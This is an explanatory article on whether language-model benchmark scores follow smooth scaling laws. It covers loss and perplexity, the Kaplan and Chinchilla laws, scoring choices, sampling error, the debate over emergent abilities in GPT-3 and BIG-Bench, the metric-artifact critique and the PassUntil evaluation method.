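# Whether benchmark accuracy follows smooth scaling laws in model size, and where such trends break down

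## Loss, perplexity and benchmark accuracy

A language model is a computer program that takes the start of a passage and assigns a probability to every candidate for the next word or word fragment. Developers train it by adjusting its internal numbers so that the fragments that actually come next receive higher probabilities. Since 2020 researchers have known that the average error of these predictions falls along a smooth curve as the model, its training text and the computing budget grow. The curve is regular enough that a developer can train a handful of small models, fit a formula called a scaling law to their errors, and forecast the error of a much larger model.

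Most people care less about a model's prediction error than about whether it can answer exam questions, do arithmetic or write working code. They measure these abilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a rule for marking the answers. It is much less clear that benchmark scores follow scaling laws than that prediction error does. Some groups have forecast a model's scores accurately before training it. Others have found scores that stay flat over a wide range of sizes and then jump, or that fall as models grow. Part of the disagreement is about what to measure and how.

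### Tokens, loss and perplexity

Models process text as tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits the text into tokens. A model's size usually means its number of parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside it. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, has 175 billion parameters.

The standard measure of prediction error is the cross-entropy loss, or simply the loss. It is the average, over all positions in a test passage, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A token predicted with certainty has a loss of 0, and a token given a probability of 1% has a loss of 4.6.

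Suppose a passage has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, and their average, the loss, is 1.39. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here exactly 4. The model's average uncertainty was the same as for a choice among four equally likely tokens.

Loss per token and perplexity both depend on the tokenizer. If another tokenizer splits the same passage into six tokens, and a second model gives the passage the same total probability (1 in 64), the loss per token halves to 0.69 and the perplexity drops to 2, although the second model predicts the text no better. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) recommends measures that avoid this dependence. The most common is bits per byte, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the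 text's total probability, divided by the text's length in bytes. For a 12-byte passage, both models score 6 bits divided by 12 bytes, or 0.5.

### The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They found that the loss L follows a power law in the number of parameters N, the number of training tokens D and the training compute C, as long as the other two are not the bottleneck. For parameters, L = (N_c/N)^0.076, where N_c is a fitted constant. The exponent is 0.095 for training tokens, and 0.050 for training compute when compute is allocated optimally.

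In a power law, multiplying the input by some factor always multiplies the output by the same factor, so doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95 whatever the starting size. The exponents are small. Ten times the compute reduces the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss through compute alone would take roughly a million times as much. Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend at the upper end of their range, though they noted that the curve has to flatten before it reaches zero. A few months later, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, extended the compute trend by two orders of magnitude and found only slight departures from it.

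Compute (C) here means the number of arithmetic operations in training. Running a token through a model with N parameters takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many, or 4N. The total is about 6N operations per token, which gives the approximation that most of the literature uses, C = 6ND, where D is the number of training tokens.

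With a fixed compute budget C, a developer can train a larger model on less text or a smaller model on more. Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any increase in compute into model size, with parameters N growing as C^0.73 and training data D only as C^0.27. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models of up to 16 billion parameters and concluded that N and D should grow in equal proportion. They attributed the disagreement partly to the learning-rate schedule, which reduces the size of the training steps over a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule length for all their models, so the loss partway through a run was higher than a shorter run with its own schedule would have reached. This made training on less data look less effective than it is. Many of Kaplan and colleagues' models were also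 very small.

To test the new rule, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. They used the same amount of compute as for Gopher, an existing model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on nearly every test.

Their law has three terms:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would incur, because many sentences have several reasonable continuations. A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and it shrinks towards zero as the model grows. B/D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. The five constants come from fitting the formula to finished training runs.

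The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published were somewhat inaccurate. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (*Chinchilla Scaling*, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from a figure in the original paper and refitted the formula. They traced the discrepancy to an optimizer that had stopped too early and to the rounding of one exponent. Their values are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366.

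With these constants, the formula gives a loss of about 1.97 for Chinchilla and 2.00 for Gopher, a tiny gap. Yet on MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style questions in 57 academic subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. The two models differed in a few other ways, such as the optimizer, so this pair can't provide an exact conversion between loss and accuracy. It does illustrate why a precise forecast of the loss may not help much in predicting a benchmark score.

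Papers on scaling usually plot these laws on logarithmic axes because a power law then appears as a straight line. If data is unlimited, the last term vanishes and L − E = A/N^α. Taking logarithms gives log(L − E) = log A − α log N, which is a straight line with slope −α. The line is straight only if E is subtracted, since the full loss L flattens as it approaches the floor at E. With the constants above, models of 100 million, 1 billion and 10 billion parameters have an excess loss of 0.80, 0.36 and 0.16, each about 45% of the one before. Their full losses are 2.61, 2.17 and 1.98, which fall by 17% and then by 9%. The laws of 2020 had no such floor and still looked straight over the range that Kaplan and colleagues measured. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 text on the theory of deep learning, treats a scaling law as a local empirical model because different ranges can have different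 slopes.

The ratio D/N, tokens per parameter, describes how a developer split the compute budget between data and model size. Chinchilla's was 20. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated nearly the same ratio for the best model at every budget, from 20 billion tokens for 1 billion parameters to 21 trillion for 1 trillion. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives that the best ratio varies as C^((α−β)/(α+β)), which is nearly constant because α and β are almost equal. The refit by Besiroglu and colleagues also implies a ratio of about 20, whereas the original constants implied about 70, which did not match the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built.

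Twenty training tokens per parameter is the best ratio only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. A developer who expects many users also pays each time the model runs, so it can make sense to train a smaller model, which is cheaper to run, on far more text. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025) call this over-training in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, and it has become normal. A table by the research group Epoch AI, *training tokens per parameter*, lists 214 for Meta's Llama 3-70B and 484 for the Chinese model Kimi K2, counting only the parameters Kimi K2 uses on any given token. Two models of equal size may therefore have had very different amounts of training, so size alone is a poor horizontal axis for comparing models from different developers.

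### How a benchmark produces a score

A zero-shot prompt contains only the benchmark question, perhaps with an instruction. A few-shot prompt adds worked examples, typically 10 to 100 in the GPT-3 experiments, without changing the model's parameters. The choice of prompt can change the slope of a trend as well as its level. On LAMBADA, where the model must predict the last word of a passage, Brown and colleagues found that few-shot prompts raised GPT-3's accuracy by about 10 points over zero-shot but lowered their smallest model's accuracy by almost 20.

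Testers usually score a multiple-choice question by computing the probability that the model gives to each answer option as a continuation of the prompt, and counting the most probable option as the model's answer. An option's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so longer options tend to get lower probabilities. Many testers correct for this by dividing the log-probability by the option's length in tokens or bytes. With or without this correction, accuracy depends only on which option ranks first. If the correct option rises from 10% to 24% while a wrong one stays at 25%, accuracy doesn't change.

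There is also a choice between scoring the full text of each option and listing the options in the prompt and scoring only the letters A to D. Biderman and colleagues compared these on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions:

| Model | Scored on answer text | Scored on answer letter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 38.0% | 26.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 50.1% | 72.4% |

Random guessing earns about 25% on these four-option questions. GPT-NeoX-20B scores close to that when scored on answer letters, but well above it on the same questions when scored on answer text. A claim that models below some size "cannot do" a task may therefore depend on how answers are scored.

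Tests that require the model to write its own answer are often scored by exact match, which gives credit only if the output matches the reference answer and none if it is nearly correct. Testers often use a pattern-matching program to find the final answer in a longer response, so a model can also lose marks for an unexpected format. Chance level on these tests is close to zero.

Matching text is a poor way to score computer code because many different programs do the same job. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced HumanEval, 164 programming problems on which a program counts as correct if it passes a set of automatic tests. The score, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts passes. To estimate it, the experimenters generated n = 200 programs per problem, counted the c that passed, and calculated 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the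 number of ways to pick k items from n. If 10 of the 200 programs pass, pass@1 is 5% and pass@10 is 41%, so a pass rate reported without k is ambiguous.

### How much of a score is luck

A benchmark is a sample of possible questions, so its score has sampling error. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of an accuracy p on n independent questions as √(p(1−p)/n), and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side.

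If a model scores 50% on 100 questions, the standard error is 5 points and the 95% interval runs from about 40% to 60%. On 10,000 questions, the standard error is ten times smaller, 0.5 points, and the interval runs from 49% to 51%. Near the chance level of 25%, the margin is 8.5 points on 100 questions and 0.85 points on 10,000. On a 100-question test, a model with a true accuracy of 30% is therefore hard to distinguish from one that guesses, and a real but gradual improvement across several model sizes can look like noise around a flat line.

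Benchmark questions often come in groups, such as several about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage may miss them all. On the reading test DROP, Miller found that accounting for this tripled the standard error. But scaling researchers normally give every model the same questions. If the models tend to miss the same ones, some of the random error from the choice of questions cancels out in the difference between their scores, so the comparison is more precise than the separate margins of error suggest.

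### Smoothness, extrapolation and averages

People who disagree about whether benchmark performance is "predictable" often mean different things by the word. It can mean that the curve is smooth, with the score changing gradually with scale over the measured range, or that a formula fitted to smaller models gives the right value for a larger one. Neither claim implies the other, and either may hold for an average over many tasks but not for a single task.

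Even for loss, a formula that fits a set of runs well can extrapolate poorly. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla formula fits the full set of runs by Hoffmann and colleagues well. When the formula is used to predict high-compute runs from low-compute ones, its forecasts get worse as the gap in compute widens.

Average accuracy can rise smoothly even when accuracy on individual tasks jumps. Suppose 50 tasks each jump from 25% to 85%, all at different model sizes. The average would rise in steps of 1.2 points, which would look like a gentle slope on a chart. Brown and colleagues plotted the average over 42 benchmarks for their eight model sizes and found a steady rise, though they warned against treating that average as a rigorous measure. The same paper contains some of the best-known examples of what researchers later called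 emergent abilities, which are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones.

The MMLU score is itself an average over 57 subjects. Chinchilla beat Gopher by 7.6 points overall, doing better on 51 subjects, tying on two and doing worse on four, including formal logic and college mathematics. Some of these subjects have only about a hundred questions, so one or two of the reversals may be due to chance. Whatever their cause, such reversals make accuracy on a single subject harder to forecast.

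Extrapolation is hardest where a curve is still flat. Accuracy has a floor at chance and a ceiling at or below 100%, so a natural guess for its shape is a logistic curve, which is smooth but starts flat, steepens and then levels off. Suppose accuracy on two invented four-choice tests follows such a curve in the logarithm of training compute. Accuracy on test A levels off at 95% and is halfway from chance to that level at 10^24 operations. Accuracy on test B levels off at 60% and reaches its halfway point with a little under half that compute.

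| Training compute (operations) | Accuracy on test A | Accuracy on test B |
|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 25.2% | 25.2% |
| 10^22 | 26.3% | 26.2% |
| 10^23 | 33.3% | 32.5% |
| 10^24 | 60.0% | 48.3% |
| 10^25 | 86.7% | 57.8% |
| 10^26 | 93.7% | 59.7% |

The curves differ by less than one point up to 10^23 operations, which is within the margin of error of a 10,000-question test, but they end up 34 points apart. With 100 questions, none of the first three rows is clearly distinguishable from guessing. The curves are so close early on because a logistic curve is almost exactly exponential far below its midpoint, and a high ceiling with a late midpoint produces the same exponential as a low ceiling with an early one.

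Forecasters in other fields know how hard it is to predict the ceiling of an S-shaped curve from its early course. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) shows that such curves can be identical early on and still level off at different heights. The survey *Forecasting* (2020) reports that some practitioners trust no estimate of the ceiling made before the curve reaches its midpoint, and adds that curve-fitting programs tend to underestimate the ceiling.

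Benchmarks are somewhat easier to forecast than epidemics or product sales, because no score can exceed 100% and the ceiling may be roughly known in advance. But a forecast can still be imprecise when the ceiling is known. Suppose a forecaster knows the correct ceiling and steepness for test A and has results from a single model, which was trained with 10^22 operations and scored 26.3% on 10,000 questions. The 95% interval around that score still leaves the curve's midpoint uncertain by a factor of about seven in compute. In practice, the forecaster must also estimate the steepness and can't be sure that the curve is logistic.

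## GPT-3, PaLM and BIG-Bench: tasks on which few-shot scores jumped

GPT-3's arithmetic scores gave rise to the claim that language models acquire some abilities suddenly. Brown and colleagues trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each on 300 billion tokens. The average benchmark score rose steadily with model size, as did scores on many individual benchmarks, but accuracy on addition and subtraction stayed low through most of the size range and then rose sharply.

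Each arithmetic test had 2,000 random problems, written as ordinary questions such as "What is 48 plus 76?", and a model got credit only for the exact answer. Each few-shot prompt contained 50 solved problems. The table shows the few-shot accuracy Brown and colleagues reported on three of the tests. For comparison, it includes TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions that the models had to answer from memory.

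| Parameters | TriviaQA | 2-digit addition | 3-digit addition | 4-digit addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 7.0% | 2.0% | 0.15% | 0.00% |
| 350 million | 16.3% | 4.1% | 0.45% | 0.05% |
| 760 million | 26.5% | 3.5% | 0.30% | 0.05% |
| 1.3 billion | 32.1% | 4.5% | 0.55% | 0.00% |
| 2.7 billion | 42.3% | 8.9% | 0.75% | 0.15% |
| 6.7 billion | 51.6% | 11.9% | 0.90% | 0.15% |
| 13 billion | 57.5% | 55.5% | 8.40% | 0.40% |
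| 175 billion | 71.2% | 100.0% | 80.4% | 25.5% |

On three-digit addition, the smallest model solved 3 of the 2,000 problems and the 6.7-billion-parameter model solved 18. The next two larger models solved 168 and 1,608. Brown and colleagues searched the training data for the three-digit problems in their test and found only 17 of the additions and 2 of the subtractions, so memorized answers can't account for much of this increase. The wrong answers often contained errors such as forgetting to carry, which suggests that the model was attempting the calculation.

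How much accuracy jumped depended on the number of solved problems in the prompt. With one instead of 50, the largest model's accuracy on three-digit addition was 65.5%, and with none it was 34.2%. The model size at which accuracy jumped depended on the number of digits, a detail that summaries sometimes omit. The 13-billion-parameter model already solved more than half of two-digit addition problems. *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models* (Wei and Tay, 2022) describes GPT-3's curve for multi-digit addition as flat, at roughly random performance, from 100 million to 13 billion parameters, which is right for four and five digits but not for two.

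### Predictable in general, unpredictable in particular

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) generalize from cases like this one in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*. A developer can predict a larger model's loss on a broad range of text, and lower loss tends to go with better scores on average. But they argue that performance on a specific task can still change abruptly and without warning. Any one task is a tiny slice of what a model can output, so performance on it can change quickly while overall loss barely moves. They compare this to the weather, which is harder to predict for a single day than for a season on average.

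Besides GPT-3's arithmetic, scores jumped in two other model families. On MMLU, the small Gopher models scored under 30% and the largest scored 60%. In a family of Google models that write computer programs, the share of generated programs that solved a given problem rose from 6% to 13% as the model grew from 68 to 138 billion parameters, after very small gains over the previous hundredfold increase in size.

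The argument explains how a jump on one task is compatible with a smooth loss curve. It doesn't establish that nobody could have forecast the jump, and Ganguli and colleagues say it is unclear when or why jumps happen. The programming example also seems to me weak evidence of a discontinuity, because a score that doubles when the model doubles in size could easily lie on a smooth, steep curve.

Either way, developers can use loss forecasts to justify the cost of a larger model, but a harmful ability may be missing from every small model they test.

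### BIG-Bench and its two scores

Three examples can't show how common such jumps are. BIG-Bench, which Srivastava and colleagues published in 2022, allowed a wider search. It is a collection of more than 200 tasks from many contributors. Its creators also proposed two numbers to describe how a family's scores change with size, and *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) restates the formulas:

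Linearity: L = I / (root mean square of the steps)

Breakthroughness: B = I / (root median square of the steps)

A step is the difference in score between one model and the next larger one. I is the highest score minus the lowest, with a minus sign if the smaller of those two models scored higher. One huge step inflates the mean of the squared steps but hardly affects their median. A sudden jump therefore gives a low L and a high B. If all steps are equal, L and B both equal the number of steps.

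GPT-3 has eight model sizes, so there are seven steps between its scores on each task. On TriviaQA, the range is 64.2 points, the root mean square step is 9.5 and the root median square step is 9.3, which gives L = 6.7 and B = 6.9. Both are close to 7, the value for a perfectly even rise. On three-digit addition, the range is 80.25 points, the root mean square step is 27.4 and the root median square step is 0.25, which gives L = 2.9 and B = 321.

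That 321 is sensitive to small changes in the median step, which is 0.25 points, or five problems out of 2,000. If the median step had been ten problems, B would have been half as large with the same jump at the end. If most steps are exactly zero, the formula for B divides by zero. Neither formula accounts for the distance between model sizes, so the 13-fold increase from 13 to 175 billion parameters counts as one step, just like the doubling before it.

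Srivastava and colleagues found that tasks with high linearity often depend on knowledge or memorization, while tasks with high breakthroughness often involve several steps or a strict scoring rule. In *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) list figure-of-speech detection, identifying chemical elements and modified arithmetic among the tasks with high breakthroughness. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) plots accuracy against the model's perplexity on held-out text for 12 high-linearity tasks and 6 high-breakthroughness tasks. Accuracy on the first group rose gradually, while accuracy on the second rose steeply once perplexity fell below 8.

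### The definition of an emergent ability

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if smaller models don't have it and larger models do. Most later work uses this definition. Accuracy on tasks that require such an ability stays near chance up to some threshold of scale and then rises well above chance. They conclude that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from smaller models.

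This definition combines an observation about the accuracy of existing models with an inference that the accuracy of larger models could not have been predicted from smaller ones. The inference holds for a forecaster who only extends the accuracy curve, but another measurement of the same small models might show a usable trend. Berti and colleagues object to the definition for a different reason. They find a claim of emergence most convincing when researchers can identify a mechanism inside the model that explains the ability, and they note that most reported cases have not been tested this way.

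To see how common emergence was, Wei and colleagues sorted 210 BIG-Bench tasks by hand. They listed 58 tasks on which scores rose smoothly, 67 emergent tasks and 45 on which no model beat chance. The other 40 fitted none of these groups, for example because scores were too noisy or got worse as models grew. Two authors made the judgments together, without a numerical rule for "near chance", and the results don't always agree with the breakthroughness scores. For example, the chemical-elements task is on the smooth list.

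"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" found no clear pattern in the kinds of task that were emergent. Analogical reasoning and word-sense disambiguation had some of the highest shares of emergent tasks. Arithmetic and mathematics had fairly low shares, which the paper calls unexpected because the earliest examples of emergence were in arithmetic.

The main evidence is a set of plots of accuracy against training compute for several model families. On a BIG-Bench test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 rose above chance at about 2 × 10^22 operations, with 13 billion parameters. LaMDA, a Google family built for dialogue, did so only at about 10^23 operations, with 68 billion parameters. LaMDA's 29-billion-parameter model used as much compute as the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 model but still scored near zero, so compute alone doesn't determine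 when a model rises above chance. The LaMDA model was trained on fewer than 5 tokens per parameter, against 23 for the GPT-3 model, and the training data also differed.

On MMLU, models trained with around 10^22 operations or fewer did no better than guessing on average. The largest GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla models, with 70 to 280 billion parameters and 3 to 5 × 10^23 training operations, did much better.

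Wei and colleagues also apply the term to techniques that help only large models. One is chain-of-thought prompting, in which the worked examples include intermediate reasoning and the model writes out its own steps before answering. On mathematical word problems, it beat ordinary prompting only in models trained with about 10^23 operations or more. Google's much larger PaLM model used it to solve 57% of the problems in the GSM8K benchmark, according to Wei and Tay.

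### Few models on each curve

A jump between two neighbouring points on a chart may be a gradual rise that nobody measured. The training details that Wei and colleagues list show how far apart the points were:

| Family | Number of models | Second-largest model | Largest model | Increase in compute between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 8 | 13 billion | 175 billion | 14-fold |
| LaMDA | 13 | 69 billion | 137 billion | 5-fold |
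| Gopher | 4 | 7.1 billion | 280 billion | 43-fold |
| Chinchilla | 4 | 7.1 billion | 70 billion | 66-fold |
| PaLM | 3 | 62 billion | 540 billion | 9-fold |

The MMLU result for Gopher and Chinchilla therefore comes from three models near chance and one far above it, with none in the large gap between them. Even the smooth curve of the invented test A in the previous section would look like a sudden jump if measured only at 10^22 and 10^24 operations.

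Wei's *137 emergent abilities of large language models* lists the model in which each ability first appeared. The list includes 67 BIG-Bench tasks and 51 MMLU subjects. For 92 of these 118, that model was the largest in its family, so the family's curve has only one point above chance. One point is enough to show that the largest model can do something the smaller ones can't, but not how sharply the ability emerged.

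### Word in Context

The Word in Context benchmark tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Random guessing gives 50% accuracy. Brown and colleagues reported that all eight GPT-3 models scored between 48.6% and 50.3% with one example in the prompt. With 32 examples, the largest model scored 55.3% on the development questions, but the 350-million-parameter model scored 55.0%, and the largest model scored only 49.4% on the separate test set.

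Brown and colleagues offered the model's design as a possible explanation. GPT-3 processes text from left to right, so it can't reinterpret the first sentence in light of the second. They suggested that a bidirectional model, which uses the context on both sides of each word, might be better at comparing two passages, and they recommended building one at GPT-3's scale.

Chinchilla also scored at chance. Then PaLM, another left-to-right model, scored clearly above chance with 540 billion parameters and about 2.5 × 10^24 training operations, eight times GPT-3's compute. Wei and colleagues point out that it did so without any of the major design changes that Brown and colleagues had proposed. The 62- and 540-billion-parameter PaLM models trained on the same number of tokens, so more text can't explain the difference in their scores.

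PaLM's result shows that a left-to-right model can do the task, but not whether a bidirectional model would have needed less compute, because the comparison doesn't include one. GPT-3's scores were flat across a 1,400-fold range of compute, and a forecaster who extended that line by another factor of eight would have wrongly predicted no improvement.

### Gradual gains beneath a flat score

Wei and colleagues raised several objections to their own evidence, including that exact-match scoring can hide gradual improvement. They considered this explanation incomplete. On three tasks where models write their own answers, they still saw the jump with measures that give partial credit. They also found jumps on multiple-choice tasks, which don't use exact-match scoring. Other researchers later argued that scoring rules such as exact match create most of the jumps.

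They then measured the LaMDA models' loss on the correct answers for six emergent BIG-Bench tasks. On all six, loss fell as the small models got larger, even though accuracy or exact match stayed near chance. One of the six, a test of logical arguments, has only 32 questions, so its accuracy curve is too noisy to support strong conclusions.

*Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) had already reported that loss on the correct answers to arithmetic problems, and to questions about the first and second presidents of the United States, improved smoothly with model size. On the president questions, tiny models gave the right names almost no probability, larger ones favoured George Washington for both, and only the largest distinguished the two. A right-or-wrong score on the second president would not have separated the first two stages.

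Wei and colleagues could not forecast the thresholds from the loss curves. On the three tasks with written answers, the loss began to fall faster at about the point where the score began to rise sharply. On the three multiple-choice tasks, the probabilities of right and wrong answers at first rose together, and accuracy improved substantially only when they diverged. A falling loss on the right answer therefore did not guarantee that accuracy would soon improve.

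### Thresholds that moved

Wei and colleagues also warned that the scale at which an ability appears is not fixed. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, the largest GPT-3 and LaMDA models scored near chance, while the 62-billion-parameter PaLM model scored above chance with fewer parameters and less training compute. They suggested that part of the reason may be PaLM's digit-by-digit encoding of numbers and its training data, which contained more code and more languages than LaMDA's.

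Some techniques that first seemed to require large models later worked in smaller ones too. Instruction fine-tuning, or further training on tasks phrased as requests, at first seemed to harm models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and to help only at around 100 billion. Another group soon obtained similar behaviour from an 11-billion-parameter model with a different architecture.

The ARC-Challenge scores in the previous section show a similar shift, with Mistral-7B scoring far above the much larger GPT-NeoX-20B. Better data and methods can lower the model size at which scores jump, and so can training on text that resembles the test.

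Over-training can lower the number of parameters at which an ability appears without lowering the compute needed to produce it. Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 13 trillion tokens takes about 5.5 × 10^23 operations, roughly as many as training Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a statistical model that estimates a capability for each AI model and a difficulty for each benchmark, without using model size. It predicts scores from the difference between the two, and a further parameter for each benchmark controls how steeply scores rise with capability. On this account, a benchmark's threshold is a level of capability, which a small model can reach if its training is good enough.

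## GPT-3's arithmetic scored in other ways

Exact match gives no credit for a nearly correct answer, so a model could improve at arithmetic for a long time before its score rose. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that this is the main reason for the jumps in GPT-3's scores and in many others. They add a second reason, that most tests have too few questions to detect the rare successes of small models.

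### From loss per token to exact match

The argument starts from the power law for loss. Suppose that a model family's loss per token on the answers to some task falls with the number of parameters N as

loss = (c/N)^a

where c and a are positive constants. Since this loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct token, undoing the logarithm gives

p = exp(−(c/N)^a)

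As N grows, (c/N)^a shrinks towards zero and p rises gradually towards 1. Now suppose that the answer has L tokens and that exact match requires all of them to be right. If p is the same for every token, and an error in one token makes an error in another neither more nor less likely, the probabilities multiply:

accuracy ≈ p^L = exp(−L(c/N)^a)

Schaeffer and colleagues used token edit distance, which gives partial credit. It is the smallest number of token additions, deletions or replacements needed to turn the model's answer into the correct one, so lower is better. If the model's answer has the right length, L tokens, and each token is correct with probability p, the expected distance is about L(1 − p), the average number of wrong tokens.

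The table compares the two measures for a five-token answer. The column for model size assumes an exponent of a = 0.5, chosen only for illustration.

| Probability p of each correct token | Relative model size | Exact match | Token edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.1% | 3.75 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 3.1% | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 39 | 32.8% | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 173 | 59.0% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 19,000 | 95.1% | 0.05 |

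Making the smallest model four times as large cuts its errors by a third but raises accuracy by only three points. The next tenfold increase in size removes 1.5 errors per answer and raises accuracy by 30 points.

The formula also explains why GPT-3 needed more parameters to add longer numbers. Accuracy stays the same only if L(c/N)^a stays the same, so an L-token answer needs a model L^(1/a) times as large as a one-token answer does. With a = 0.5, a five-token answer needs a model 25 times as large. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) derives the same factor for answers that consist of several fields.

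### What 100 questions can detect

A model with p = 0.25 has a true accuracy of about 0.1% on five-token answers. On a test of 100 questions, it has a 91% chance of getting every one wrong, so it will usually score the same as a model that can't do the task at all. A tester would need about 3,000 questions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one correct answer.

Models well above the weakest can also score zero. A score of zero out of 100 is compatible with a true accuracy of up to about 3%, and 3% accuracy on five-token answers corresponds to a per-token accuracy, p, of almost 0.5. The models in the first two rows of the table could therefore both score zero, although one makes far fewer errors than the other.

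Token edit distance gives more information about the same answers, because 100 answers contain 500 tokens. If errors are independent, the average distance for the model with p = 0.25 will usually fall within 0.2 of its expected value of 3.75, so the model is easy to distinguish from the one with p = 0.5, whose expected distance is 2.5.

### Tests on GPT-3, BIG-Bench and vision networks

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument on the four sizes of GPT-3 that OpenAI offered publicly in March 2023, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in each prompt. On answers of four or five digits, accuracy showed the familiar jump as model size increased, but the token edit distance of the same outputs improved gradually.

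They then generated more problems and found that every model scored above chance. Accuracy also fell by a roughly constant factor with each additional digit in the answer, as p^L implies.

Four models are too few to establish that a curve is smooth, especially when the largest is 26 times the size of the next largest. The small models' above-chance accuracy is better evidence, because it contradicts the claim that they lacked the ability altogether.

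The researchers had no access to the outputs of most other model families, so they reanalysed published BIG-Bench results. They computed the breakthroughness score described in the previous section and found possible jumps under at most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics. Exact match and multiple-choice grade, BIG-Bench's name for ordinary accuracy on multiple-choice questions, accounted for over 92% of the BIG-Bench cases in Wei's hand-made list of emergent abilities.

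The 92% is weaker evidence than it looks, because these two metrics may also be the usual ones for BIG-Bench tasks in general. If so, they would dominate any list of emergent tasks even if they had nothing to do with the jumps. Changing the metric while keeping the task and the models fixed is more informative. Schaeffer and colleagues did this by taking tasks on which LaMDA's multiple-choice grade jumped and rescoring them with the Brier score. With two options, the Brier score is the squared difference between 1 and the probability that the model gives to the correct option. The jumps disappeared, though the Brier score also has limits.

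"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also warns that some jumps may be flukes. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and 10 model families. That makes roughly 88,000 combinations (the paper puts the total at about a million), and a few would look like jumps by chance.

Finally, they deliberately produced jumps in image-processing networks, where they knew of no earlier reports of jumps. They trained autoencoders, which compress and then reconstruct images, in a range of sizes. The average reconstruction error fell smoothly as size increased, but the share of images with an error below a chosen cutoff rose abruptly. Similarly, transformers that classified handwritten characters improved gradually when scored on single characters, but abruptly when scored on getting a whole sequence right. These experiments show that a metric can turn gradual improvement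 into a jump, but not that one did so in any particular language model.

The researchers' claims became more modest over time. In a May 2023 version of the paper, they called the choice of metric "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities. That same month, Schaeffer argued in Stanford HAI's *AI’s Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023) that if artificial general intelligence emerges, "we should be able to see it coming". In the NeurIPS version later that year, the researchers called the metric "possibly responsible for some" of the claimed abilities and accepted that others may be genuinely abrupt. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, also concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not all.

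### Sampling until an answer is right

Researchers can measure a tiny accuracy by writing thousands of new questions or by asking the same question thousands of times. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) took the second approach in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*. In their method, PassUntil, a model keeps generating answers to a question until r of them are correct. If that takes K attempts, the estimated pass rate is r/K. For example, if r = 1 and the first correct answer comes on the 4,000th attempt, the estimate is 0.025%. They set r to 1 or 2 and usually capped the attempts at 100,000.

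The method suits tasks on which guessing almost never works, unlike multiple-choice questions, where lucky guesses hide any small gain.

To test whether such pass rates follow a scaling law, Hu and colleagues trained two series of seven models, from 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters, on 20 tokens per parameter. One series learned from computer code and the other from code and ordinary text. They assumed essentially the same formula as Schaeffer and colleagues, with a pass rate of exp(−kN^−a), where k is a constant. Taking logarithms twice gives

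log(−log(pass rate)) = log k − a log N

which is a straight line when plotted against log N. They fitted this line to the six smaller models and forecast the pass rate of the largest.

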